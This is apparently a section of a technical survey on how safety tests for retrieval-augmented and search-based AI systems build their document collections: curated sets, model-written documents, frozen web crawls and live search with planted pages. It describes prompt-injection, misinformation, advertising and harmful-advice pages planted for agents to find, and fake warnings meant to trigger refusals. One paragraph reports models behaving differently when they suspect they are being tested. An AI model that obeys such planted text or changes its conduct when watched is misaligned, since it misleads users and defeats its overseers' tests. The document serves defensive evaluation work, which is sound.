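Balancing the categories removes surplus questions but doesn't add any to categories that have too few. Only five questions about biological weapons are left, so one answer changes a model's score in that category by 20 points. The researchers found that articles containing the answer caused the largest increases in harm on mostly technical subjects, including explosives, drugs and chemical weapons. Biological weapons did not follow this pattern, except with Qwen, but five questions are too few to show that the models are safer on that subject.

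The mix of subjects also affects the overall score. Averaged across models and conditions, a majority of the judges flagged 26.2% of answers about explosives, 9.2% of those about abuse, and 17.4% of all answers in the balanced version. If each category's rate stayed the same in the full version, the extra questions about explosives and other technical subjects would raise the overall rate to about 20.1%.

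A collection can also be curated from the open web. Nawal and colleagues searched for pages related to each of 320 harmful requests. One model wrote the queries, a search tool combined results from Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and GPT-4 graded the pages for relevance and for how far they opposed or enabled the request. The first model then received feedback on the results and tried again, for up to ten rounds. The researchers wanted one page at each of five grades for every request, or 1,600 pages in all, and found 1,405. They stored the pages so that every model read the same text. This method finds material that Wikipedia would not accept, but the researchers chose the nearly even spread from opposing to enabling pages, which does not reflect what a search would normally return.

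### Documents written by models

Sometimes the document that a test needs does not exist, or the tester should not use it, as with real medical records. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes how researchers replace sensitive text with generated variants that expose less personal information. Tests of misleading documents often require a true and a false version of the same page, matched to one question, and a model can write thousands of these pairs cheaply.

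*SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is an early example that still relied mostly on people. The researchers took Chinese news reports from August and September 2024 and had the language model DeepSeek write a question and eight supporting passages for each. They kept 100 questions after manual checks, then added four kinds of harmful text: repetitive passages with only part of the answer, passages that contradict the true ones, hidden advertising, and fake safety warnings that try to make the tested model refuse.

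DeepSeek wrote the repetitive passages and a fixed template produced the warnings, but people wrote the contradictions and advertisements. Liang and colleagues argue that models are not suited to writing contradictions unsupervised. A model may change a key fact, such as the year of an event, so that the passage is about something else and no longer contradicts the original. A system that ignored this irrelevant passage would then look robust when it had not been tested against a contradiction.

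The team tested four retrievers, two filters and eight language models, and found weaknesses against all four attacks. Smaller models often did better than GPT-4o and DeepSeek. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, lists the sample size and the restriction to Chinese as the test's limitations. With 100 questions, a measured failure rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

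Newer collections rely much more on models to write the documents. *RAGStress* (2026) starts from 14,042 exam questions. For each one, Claude 3 Haiku wrote 12 corrupted documents, covering four types of error at three levels of severity. With one clean document per question, the collection has 182,546 documents, all short passages in the style of a reference article.

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the stored collection with a model that writes one result each time a search agent sends a query. The experimenter sets three probabilities beforehand: that the source looks trustworthy, that the document is relevant, and that its claims are true. To write a true document, the model uses verified evidence for the question. For a false one, it is told to introduce severe errors. An untrustworthy result gets an address from a list of known misleading websites, and an irrelevant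 one is a sound document about another question.

Rousseau and colleagues ran 12 systems on 400 questions under seven settings, for a total of 33,600 runs. The apparent quality of the source had almost no effect on some small open search agents. One of them, Search-R1, answered between 78% and 80% of questions correctly however dubious the websites looked, with no clear change in how often it declined to answer. The systems using OpenAI's GPT-5 models were more cautious when sources looked untrustworthy. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 22.5% of questions when every source looked untrustworthy, compared with 14.0% when none did. SafeRAG, by contrast, found an advantage for smaller models, but it tested different attacks and models, so neither result settles whether larger models are safer against bad documents.

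The experiment also shows why a no-retrieval baseline matters for tests of false documents. When given only false documents, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of one set of questions correctly. The questions were old and about well-known facts, so the model could often ignore the documents and answer from memory. On newer and more obscure questions, accuracy fell almost to zero for all systems. A tester who used only the first set could easily conclude that the model was skeptical of the false documents, when it was answering from memory.

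Generated documents don't always have the properties the tester asked for. Three annotators checked a sample of 50 documents, giving 100 judgments. They agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time on trustworthiness and 85.5% on factual accuracy. In most of the disagreements on accuracy, an annotator found something false in a document that was meant to be true. This happened in 13 of the 69 judgments on such documents. The annotators often disagreed with each other about this, but a setting labeled 100% true may well include some errors.

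In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), software first defines a set of facts, then fills templates with them to create both documents and questions. The correct answers are certain because the facts came first, and a new random seed produces a new collection. Templates seem to suit records and forms, which are naturally uniform, but not forum posts.

### Repeating the test

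A stored curated collection makes a test easy to repeat because every model receives the same text. Running RAG-Safety-Bench on all five models took about 74 hours of computing on a single type of graphics processor. DeepStress offers control but doesn't give every agent the same text. Two agents that phrase their searches differently get different documents, so a comparison between them is fair only on average.

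Storing the documents also protects the test against changes in the model that wrote them. The RAGStress procedure reproduces the same documents only with the same version of Claude 3 Haiku, and outsiders cannot keep a copy of that model. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) describes a test whose designers generated false passages with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B but kept only Llama's because anyone can download that model.

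A collection that stays the same for years may end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. Writing new documents helps less than people often assume. *SHELF* (2026) cites earlier work in which the usual check, a search for shared runs of words, failed to detect that a model had been trained on a reworded copy of a test.

### What a hand-picked collection misses

RAG-Safety-Bench gives the articles directly to the model because a weak retriever could miss the dangerous one and make the model look safe. The quality of a retriever therefore cannot affect the score. Liang and colleagues measured how much this matters by inserting harmful passages at three points in the pipeline. The attacks worked best when the passages went straight to the model, after any filter, and worst when they had to be retrieved from the collection. The retriever did not return about half of the repetitive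 passages planted there. A test that gives documents directly to the model thus measures the worst case, in which the harmful ones have already been retrieved.

Adding a retriever to such a collection does not fully solve the problem, because questions written from documents are easier to match with those documents. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 generated questions for a university chatbot with 322 that students had submitted in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8. The right source appeared among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the student questions that had a single source page. Nearly half of the students' questions had no such page, often because they needed live or personal information. If the same is true of harmful questions, a generated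 test will overstate the exposure rate for real users, who type short and vague requests.

Writing style can distort retrieval too. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) cites earlier findings that neural retrievers often rank model-written passages above human-written ones with a similar meaning. For retrievers that match words, the preference varies, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). If a tester plants generated hazardous documents among real web pages and uses an embedding-based retriever, the planted documents may rank higher than human-written ones would, making the measured exposure rate too high. If the filler is generated and the hazardous pages are real, the same preference would make the rate too low.

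*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives an example of uniform style. When a model tried to tell real course reviews from generated ones, the signs it listed included overly polished prose and overly balanced structure. Revising the prompt reduced several of these signs. Rousseau and colleagues likewise warn that their documents may be cleaner and less varied than real search results. It is unclear whether this makes a system look safer, because a clean false page may be either more persuasive than a messy one or easier to recognize as false.

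Hazards are also far too common in most curated collections. In RAG-Safety-Bench, the exposure rate is 100% in the answer-bearing condition and zero in the others, whereas An and colleagues measured 5.3% when they searched Wikipedia. Ministral correctly answered 90.7% of the harmful questions with answer-bearing articles and 18.8% with on-topic ones. Weighting these two scores by an exposure rate of 5.3% gives 22.6%, which is below the 26.0% that Ministral scored without any documents. Depending on the exposure rate, the same measurements could therefore be used to claim that retrieval more than triples the number of correct harmful answers or that it slightly reduces them. The calculation is only rough because the two studies used different questions, but testers should always report the exposure rate next to the score.

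Finally, a model may recognize the material as artificial and behave differently. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features for fake or suspicious content made it mention tests less and misbehave more. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, making simulated tests more realistic increased worrying behavior in three models and reduced it in a fourth. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, citing one study that found little effect and another in which awareness raised a model's refusal rate. These studies did not vary the documents in a RAG collection, so the effect there is unknown. Better-written documents may not remove the effect, because a high-stakes task can itself make a model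 suspect a test (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

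## Frozen copies of the web

A frozen web collection contains real pages that nobody wrote for a safety test, so they vary in style and reliability and rarely match the test questions as neatly as generated documents do. But researchers built the best-known collections to train language models or study search engines, and they discarded most of what they found. The amount of hazardous text left for a tester to find depends heavily on what they discarded.

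### From crawl to clean text

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes each step in making FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens that the AI company Hugging Face released as training data. FineWeb comes from 96 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public archive that has been copying web pages since 2007. Each snapshot covers only a small part of the web, so a dangerous page that is missing from one could easily be in the next. *ClueWeb22* (Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) compares the snapshots of July and August 2022 and reports about 104 million pages that the crawler successfully downloaded in both months, roughly 4% of the August total, although most of the websites were the same.

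Software then extracts the main text of each page and drops menus and footers. This matters for tests of indirect prompt injection, because an attacker can hide an instruction in text that human visitors never see. Overwijk and colleagues built their own collection, ClueWeb22, with software that opens each page in a browser. The software leaves advertisements and blog comments out of the main text, and labels text as invisible if it is fully transparent or less than two pixels wide and high. A tester who deletes the invisible text to clean up the collection also deletes places where an attacker could hide an instruction.

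The next filters use the page's address and language. FineWeb excludes addresses on a list of adult sites and keeps only pages that a classifier considers English. *RefinedWeb*, a similar collection, also excluded Wikipedia because its makers expected people to combine it with curated sources. These steps left 48% of RefinedWeb's original pages, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). Quality filters and the removal of duplicates then each cut the remainder roughly in half, bringing the total removed to nearly 90%.

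Quality filters mostly check a page's form, so a well-punctuated article with dangerous advice can pass them. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these three rules removed about 22% of the text. The line-length rule could remove a list of parts or a thread of short forum replies. Another rule removes every page with a curly bracket, which is common in program code, so Penedo and colleagues warn that FineWeb probably contains little code. That is a serious gap for a safety test, since most of the hazardous documents in An and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment were about malware.

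The researchers chose the filtering rules by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing the models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Apart from the list of adult sites, they did not choose rules for safety, and they acknowledge that a significant number of toxic or harmful documents remain.

### Removing duplicates

FineWeb's method for finding duplicates, called MinHash, compares the runs of five consecutive words in two pages. It reduces each page to 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. If the pages have a similarity of $s$, each number matches with probability $s$, so the probability of treating them as duplicates is

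$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}.$$

This is 56% for a similarity of 0.7, 92% for 0.8 and 98.8% for 0.85. The software keeps one randomly chosen page from each group of duplicates.

If someone copies a long medical page and changes one dose, the two pages are almost identical, so removing near-duplicates will leave only one of them, possibly the one with the wrong dose. A collection filtered this way is therefore poorly suited to testing whether a system detects that two versions of a page disagree, unless the tester adds the altered copies afterwards.

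Removing more duplicates does not always make a collection cleaner. When Penedo and colleagues removed them across all the snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens were left, and the text that survived from a 2013 snapshot had more advertising and more incoherent lists of keywords than the text they had removed. They then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens before the last filters. FineWeb can therefore contain dozens of copies of the same page from different years, and a search across all the snapshots could return five of them as the top five results.

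### ClueWeb22, FineWeb and C4

C4 is older and comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) published three versions of it. The first has 1.1 billion pages filtered only by language, the second has the 395 million that also passed the quality filters, and the final version has the 365 million left after a further filter for offensive words.

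| Collection | Source | Size | What its makers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb22 | Index of a commercial search engine, around February 2022 | 10 billion pages in 207 languages, with a subset of the 200 million most popular | Spam, adult pages, some sites about private individuals, and pages with hardly any visitors |
| FineWeb | 96 Common Crawl snapshots, 2013 to 2024 | About 15 trillion tokens in English | Listed adult sites, badly formatted pages, most code, duplicates within a snapshot, and email and IP addresses |
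| C4, final version | One Common Crawl snapshot, April 2019 | 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens in English | Pages with a listed offensive word, very short pages, most code, and all lines without final punctuation |

C4's filters delete single lines as well as whole pages. If a page has an introduction in full sentences followed by a list of ingredients, the filters may keep the introduction and delete the list. In a safety test, such a page would still be on topic but would no longer contain the answer, and the tester might not notice.

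The filter for offensive words removed about 30 million pages. It uses a list originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by subject, only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The filter can therefore remove a sound medical page but keep an article about explosives that contains no rude words. It also removed 42% of the pages in African American English but only 6.2% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, used the version without these filters for a competition on health misinformation, and that version seems the better choice for most safety tests too.

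Overwijk and colleagues selected ClueWeb22's pages by popularity. They used a model to estimate how likely each page in the search engine's index was to satisfy someone who clicked on it, whatever the person had searched for. The smallest subset, ClueWeb22-B, comes from the most popular pages, such as Wikipedia articles and major news sites. The full collection adds less popular pages, but the researchers left out the least visited group, which makes up most of the web that crawlers discover, because its quality was very low.

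ClueWeb22-B is a reasonable sample of what most people read, but it probably understates exposure for rare, harmful questions. A page that answers such a question may have few visitors and so a low score, even though a search for that question would put it near the top. The full collection should be better, but nobody appears to have compared the two with harmful questions.

The two kinds of crawl also cover different parts of the web. About 444 million (14%) of the 3.1 billion pages in the July 2022 Common Crawl snapshot were also in ClueWeb22. A tester can't assume that an exposure rate measured on one collection applies to the other, even when both date from the same year.

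### Agreement with commercial search

To use any of these collections in a test, someone has to index it and build a search service. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) does this for the English part of ClueWeb22-B, with about 87 million pages, and for a FineWeb snapshot from December 2024, with over 180 million. The index stores each page as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Comparing a question with every vector would take too long, so the software follows links between similar vectors and finds 90% to 95% of the ten closest matches, depending on how thoroughly it searches. Researchers can send a query and get a ranked list of pages, or send a web address and get the page as the crawler saved it.

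Ning and colleagues took 1,000 complex questions from Bing's search logs and gave them to systems that search the web and write reports. Five of the systems answered the questions twice, first with their usual commercial search service and then with ClueWeb22-B. A language model listed the key points in the pages that Bing users had clicked on for each question, then checked what share of those points each report covered and what share the report contradicted.

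| System | Covered, commercial | Covered, frozen | Contradicted, commercial | Contradicted, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6% | 64.7% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9% | 42.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| HuggingFace-DeepSearch | 33.0% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Search-o1 | 28.9% | 29.9% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Search-R1 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The average scores are similar, and only two systems, which were almost tied, swap places in the ranking by coverage. Ning and colleagues conclude that the frozen collection is a reliable substitute for commercial search. But the comparison favors the frozen collection, because the key points come from pages in ClueWeb22 that users clicked on. That may be why four of the five systems covered more points with it.

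Agreement was weaker on individual questions. For the stronger systems, coverage was moderately to highly correlated between the two search services. Whether the cited pages supported the report's claims was hardly correlated across services. A tester could therefore get an accurate average from a frozen collection but misidentify the questions on which a system fails. This is a bigger problem for safety tests than for tests of report writing, since a few bad answers may matter more than the average.

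ClueWeb22-B is still in use. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) uses its 100 largest English websites, which contain 18.4 million pages. This saves a lot of indexing, but a safety test that did the same would leave out all the small sites, where moderation may be weaker.

### Same documents, different retriever

*BrowseComp-Plus* uses a much smaller collection of 100,195 documents. It is based on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard research questions with short answers but no supporting pages. OpenAI's o3 model searched for pages that supported each part of each answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for more where it was incomplete, and 830 questions passed.

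The researchers also added distractors, documents that look relevant but don't help answer the question. To find them, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each. On average, a question has 6.1 supporting documents and 76 distractors. A safety tester could use the same method to find on-topic documents for a harmful question. These would compete with the documents that contain the answer much more realistically than random filler does.

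Because the documents were fixed, the researchers could replace BM25 with an embedding-based retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and see how much the retriever mattered. The table gives the share of questions that eight models from 2025 answered correctly.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
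| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Every model improved, but by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fourth place to last, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose from last to fourth. When GPT-4.1 received all the supporting documents without having to search, it answered 93.5% correctly. RAG-Safety-Bench supplies its articles in a similar way, and the GPT-4.1 result shows how much performance on such a test can differ from performance with documents the model had to find.

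When *BrowseComp-Plus* added the educational web pages that helped BM25 and hurt the embedding-based retrievers, the collection grew to 9.77 million documents, almost 100 times its original size (the paper says ten times). The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, also fell with the embedding-based retriever, from 10.4% to 7.1%, and rose with BM25, from 3.5% to 5.4%. *BrowseComp-Plus* argues that the small collection is large enough because the retrievers stayed in the same order. But the gap between them shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, and the paper tested only two models, both weak, so the result offers little reassurance to someone who needs the score itself to be accurate.

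The same model can get different results from the same documents depending on its search tools. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the *BrowseComp-Plus* files with ordinary command-line tools instead of a retriever. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 80.0%, mainly because it made better use of the documents it found. The standard search tool in *BrowseComp-Plus* shows only the first 512 tokens of each document, while the average document has more than 5,000 words. A model using that tool will never see a harmful detail or an injected instruction that comes later in the document, but a model that can open the file might.

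DeepResearchGym and *BrowseComp-Plus* measure whether a system completes its task, not whether its answers are safe. Their methods carry over to safety tests, as does the warning that the retriever and the search tool can change which model looks best. The effect sizes do not carry over, and even the direction of the effects is uncertain. A better retriever would probably raise the exposure rate by finding more documents that answer a harmful question. But it might lower the rate when pages are designed to deceive a search engine, as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, where BM25 exposed more harmful content than rankers built on language models.

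### What a frozen copy loses

If the tester stores the index, the retriever and its settings along with the pages, the same query will return the same ranking next year. Search agents may still write different queries between runs, so their scores will vary somewhat. Searching a frozen copy also costs nothing apart from computing, whereas commercial services often charge for each query.

A frozen copy of the web lacks recent material. ClueWeb22 contains no false rumors about events after early 2022, and it predates ChatGPT, so it has little of the AI-written material that now competes for places in search results. (Older collections do contain some machine-written text, such as the machine translations in Google Patents, the website with the most text in C4.) ClueWeb22 also lacks attacks on current systems, because people who want to manipulate a search agent today will adapt their pages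 to current agents and ranking methods.

A frozen copy also loses the search engine's protection. Commercial engines can demote or hide suspicious pages at search time, but a retriever that compares vectors ranks pages by their similarity to the query, regardless of whether they are trustworthy. This could make the measured exposure rate too high, while the filters applied to the crawl could make it too low. The two errors might partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

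Websites can also treat visitors differently. Overwijk and colleagues noticed that sites such as Google, Twitter and Pinterest made up much less of Common Crawl once failed downloads were excluded. They note that many sites limit crawlers but have a reason to admit those of commercial search engines. A site could go further and show AI agents different text from what it shows people. A frozen copy contains only what the crawler received, so it cannot reveal such differences. Zhong and colleagues expect more publishers to put their content behind interfaces made for AI agents, and an ordinary crawl would miss that content.

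It is harder to measure how quickly a copy becomes outdated. *BrowseComp-Plus* dropped 137 of its 1,142 original questions (12%) because at least one of the pages o3 had cited for each could not be downloaded. But o3 had invented some of the addresses, and some pages may have blocked the download, so the 12% is not the rate at which pages disappear. The small overlap between the two monthly Common Crawl snapshots doesn't measure that rate either, since the crawler mostly chose different pages. A tester could measure both kinds of change directly by repeating the test's searches after a week and again after a month, and counting how many of the original results have moved or vanished.

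A model is more likely to have been trained on FineWeb or C4 than on curated documents, because both collections were built for training language models. The no-retrieval baseline detects only some of this exposure, since what a model learned from a page may affect its answers only when part of that page appears in the prompt.

### Who can repeat the test

FineWeb's license requires little more than attribution, although Common Crawl's terms of use also apply. Anyone can download C4 too, but the version without quality filters takes up 2.3 terabytes compressed.

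ClueWeb22 is for research only. According to the Lemur Project's *The ClueWeb22 Dataset*, an organization has to sign an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University, and everyone who uses the data must sign as well. Processing the agreement takes two to four weeks. The text of the 200 million most popular pages is then free to download and takes up 511 gigabytes. The text of all 10 billion pages comes on three hard disks for $1,530. A tester who needs the pages' original code, for instance to look for hidden instructions, can get it on eight disks for $4,985, but only for the 2 billion most popular pages.

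DeepResearchGym lets researchers search both of its collections for free, though they still need the license for ClueWeb22. This saves them the considerable work of building an index. The vectors for 87 million pages would take up about 360 gigabytes at four bytes per number. But a test that relies on the service can be repeated only while it stays online and unchanged, so Ning and colleagues also publish the code for running it locally.

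## Live search and live results with a planted page

A test on live search includes recent pages, commercial ranking and spam filters, all of which a frozen copy lacks. But the tester can't control most of what reaches the model and may never be able to repeat the test exactly.

### From query to answer

Suppose a user asks which antivirus software protects best against ransomware. The agent writes a query and sends it to a search service. The service ranks the pages in its index, demotes or hides some, and returns a list of addresses, titles and short excerpts. A reader tool opens pages from the list and extracts their text, which the agent's software may cut to a maximum length. The model then searches again or answers.

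Testers usually pay outside services to search the web and read pages. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 203 everyday and professional research tasks. The agents searched through Serper, which resells Google results, and read pages through Jina Reader. Dong and colleagues used the same two services for SafeSearch.

Neither company tells the tester how Google ranked the pages. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of agents that search with images, notes that the search service doesn't reveal a fixed version of its ranking model. Results also vary with time, place and provider. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) describes the same problem with Tavily, a search service that doesn't disclose its index, ranking or update schedule. Testers therefore can't repeat a test exactly, and the paper advises treating a score as an average over many states of the service. An agent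 may fail on a question only because the useful page ranked lower that day.

The pages also change. *LongSearchEval* (2026) warns that a page an agent has cited may change, redirect, disappear or block visitors before anyone checks it. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that CAPTCHAs and other bot defenses interfere with automated tests and will probably become stricter. A blocked page is especially misleading in a safety test, because if the only dangerous page blocks the reader tool, the model will probably give a safe answer and the tester may credit the model for it.

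### How fast the results change

Some questions depend on the date much more than others. *LiveSearch* (2026) uses financial questions whose correct answers come from a program connected to professional data. Over three consecutive days, the correct answer changed for 70% of them. Overall accuracy could stay flat over those days even though verdicts on individual questions changed.

Rankings of agents seem to last longer. *EverydayBench* (2026), which has 77 tasks of ordinary online work, tested three agents twice, 30 days apart. The agents stayed in the same order because the gaps between them were larger than the changes in their scores. *LIFESEARCH* ran all its tests within a few days in August 2026, and each agent did every task three times. The standard deviation of each agent's overall score was between 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points.

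Testers can therefore use live search to compare agents' average scores if they work quickly and the scores are not too close. Live search is much worse for investigating a single dangerous answer, because the page that caused it may be gone the next day.

### Services that close or change

A tester can also lose the search service. Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs, which let outside software query Bing, on August 11, 2025. It had announced this only three months earlier, according to PPC Land. Microsoft directs former customers to a tool that supplies web data to AI agents on its cloud platform. That tool may be of little use to a tester who needs the raw list of results, for instance to add a page to it.

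Google has closed a similar interface to new customers and plans to shut it down on January 1, 2027, according to its *Custom Search JSON API* page. The suggested replacement searches up to 50 websites. Anyone who needs to search the whole web has to contact the company about a separate service, according to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*.

Resellers still offer access to Google's results, but Google has sued one of them, SerpApi. A federal court dismissed Google's claims under US copyright law in July 2026, as Southern (2026) reported in *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*. Google lost again in November but got 21 days to amend its complaint, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. A decision against reselling could also affect Serper, a separate company that SafeSearch, *LIFESEARCH*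 and *VistaHop* all depend on.

### Test answers on the web

An agent with live search may find the test itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such leaks in six sets of medical questions. Sometimes a search result pointed to a site that hosts test questions. In other cases the agent opened a page that had the question or its source text but no answer, or one that had both the question and the answer.

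Only pages with both had a consistent effect. The open agent Tongyi DeepResearch opened such pages for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA and for between 1% and 8% in the other five sets. MedMCQA is older, and many websites have copied it. On that set, the agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time when it found the leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. The first figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted steps without an answer as wrong.

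Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4 percentage points. The estimate assumes the questions with leaks were about as hard as the others. This is doubtful because the agent's choice of searches may depend on how hard it finds a question.

The leakage rate depends heavily on the search service. For the first 100 questions of another set, MedQA, Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60, Step Deep Research for nine, and Valyu Deep Research for none. Valyu appears to search selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, and its leakage rate was 78% on a test whose questions come from PubMed. But leakage does not always raise the score much. Gemini got 99% of the MedQA questions right with search and 97% without.

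Safety tests can leak in the same way. An agent might find a published list of harmful questions with their expected unsafe answers, which would raise the exposure rate. Or it might look more skeptical than it is because it found an article explaining that a claim in the test is false. Blocking the best-known hosts of test data would not be enough, because forums and exam-preparation sites also copy questions. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated collections, restricted access to test questions, and complete logs of what agents search for and read. A tester who still uses live search can at least keep the logs and check them for leaks.

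### Saving live results

Testers can make live search more repeatable by storing what it returns. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of scientific safety risks, uses live search to gather evidence for scoring answers. Its software excludes anything published after April 15, 2026. It stores each response under a key made from the query, the search settings and the date filter, and reuses that response whenever the same search is repeated. The researchers published the stored responses so anyone can repeat the scoring without paying for searches.

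This is harder when the system under test is a search agent. A new agent will often write queries that nobody has stored, so it will get today's results where earlier agents got last month's. Agents that work very differently are likely to share few queries. In *LIFESEARCH*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps per task and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The tester also has to store the text of the pages, not just their addresses, because pages can change.

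A date filter does not solve the problem either, because someone may have edited an old page since. Agents can also ignore a cutoff date set by the task, as some in *LIFESEARCH* did when they used current figures.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* recommends testing all agents within a short period and publishing the raw search responses. *VistaHop* records the provider, the time, each query and the ranked results. Such a record is a small frozen collection, but unlike ClueWeb22 or FineWeb, it preserves a commercial engine's ranking of the pages.

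### The SafeSearch test

The SafeSearch test by Dong and colleagues combines saved live results with a generated page. Their software intercepts the search results and adds the page before the agent sees them. (Zhan and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated training method.) Dong and colleagues wanted to know what agents do when a bad page turns up, and waiting for one would have been slow. Finding no real page with an injected instruction also doesn't show that an agent would resist one. Pushing a bad page up the real Google rankings would have exposed other people to it.

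The test has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. For each case, OpenAI's o4-mini model invented a realistic situation, an innocent question and the harm that should result. It also wrote guidelines for the planted page and a checklist for judging the answer. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote the page, with a date matching the test's. In one advertising case, the question is which protein powder is best for building muscle, and the planted page promotes a particular product.

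The researchers tried each case on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and kept the case only if the model produced the intended harm with the planted page and not without it. They had to generate 2,590 cases to get 300. Nearly a third of the advertising cases passed, but only about 7% of those for harmful advice and prompt injection.

The researchers tested each of the 17 models, nine proprietary and eight open, in up to three designs. In the search workflow, software searches for the user's exact words and gives the model the results. With tool calling, the model decides what to search for and can search up to three times. The deep research design splits the question into several searches, reviews the results and searches again if necessary. The planted page appeared only in the first search, always after the real results. The researchers reused the real results across agents where they could. They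 ran every case three times, so each combination of model and design produced 900 answers.

Five models went through all three designs, with these shares of unsafe answers:

| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
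| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling had the best result in the paper, at 4.6%. GPT-5-mini got 4.9% and GPT-5 got 5.0%, so the three are only about four answers apart out of 900. The researchers also tested Claude two months after most of the others, and some of its search results were new, so it would be unwise to call any of the three the safest.

The planted pages clearly caused the failures. Without them, the unsafe rate averaged 0.81% across models and designs. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is more reliable than the safety judges in many other tests because it only had to check for the specific harm on the checklist. Two people and the judge all agreed on 95% of a sample of 200 answers.

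The number of searches seems to matter more than the design. When GPT-4.1-mini could choose how often to search, its rate with tool calling stayed at about 74% whether the limit was three, six or nine, probably because it usually stopped early. When the software forced it to use every search, the rate fell to 49.9% with three searches and 36.7% with nine. The deep research design did worse than tool calling when forced to make nine searches, at 46.2%. More searching gave the model more chances to find pages that contradicted the planted one.

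Agents resisted prompt injection best and misinformation worst. GPT-5 in the search workflow gave unsafe answers in 5.0% of the injection cases and 35.6% of the misinformation cases. One misinformation question is about liver damage from a new migraine drug called Neurozap. The drug appears to be invented. If so, the real search results are unlikely to contain anything that directly refutes the planted page. Cases like this may make misinformation look harder to resist than it would be for a real drug that doctors and regulators have written about.

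### Reading the failure rates

Every SafeSearch case includes a bad page written for that exact question, so the exposure rate is 100%. GPT-4.1-mini's 90.5% is therefore its failure rate when such a page is present, not its failure rate in ordinary use. With tool calling, the model's unsafe rate was 77.8% with the planted page and 0.1% without it. If such a page turned up for one question in a hundred, the formula for combining exposure and susceptibility would give an overall unsafe rate of about 0.9%.

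Filtering the cases also raises the rates, because the researchers discarded every case in which the page failed to mislead Qwen3-8B. In a separate experiment, they compared advertising cases that had misled only Qwen3-8B with ones that had also misled GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. Another model, o4-mini, gave unsafe answers in 49.7% of the first group and 86.4% of the second. The choice of filtering model can therefore change the score a great deal.

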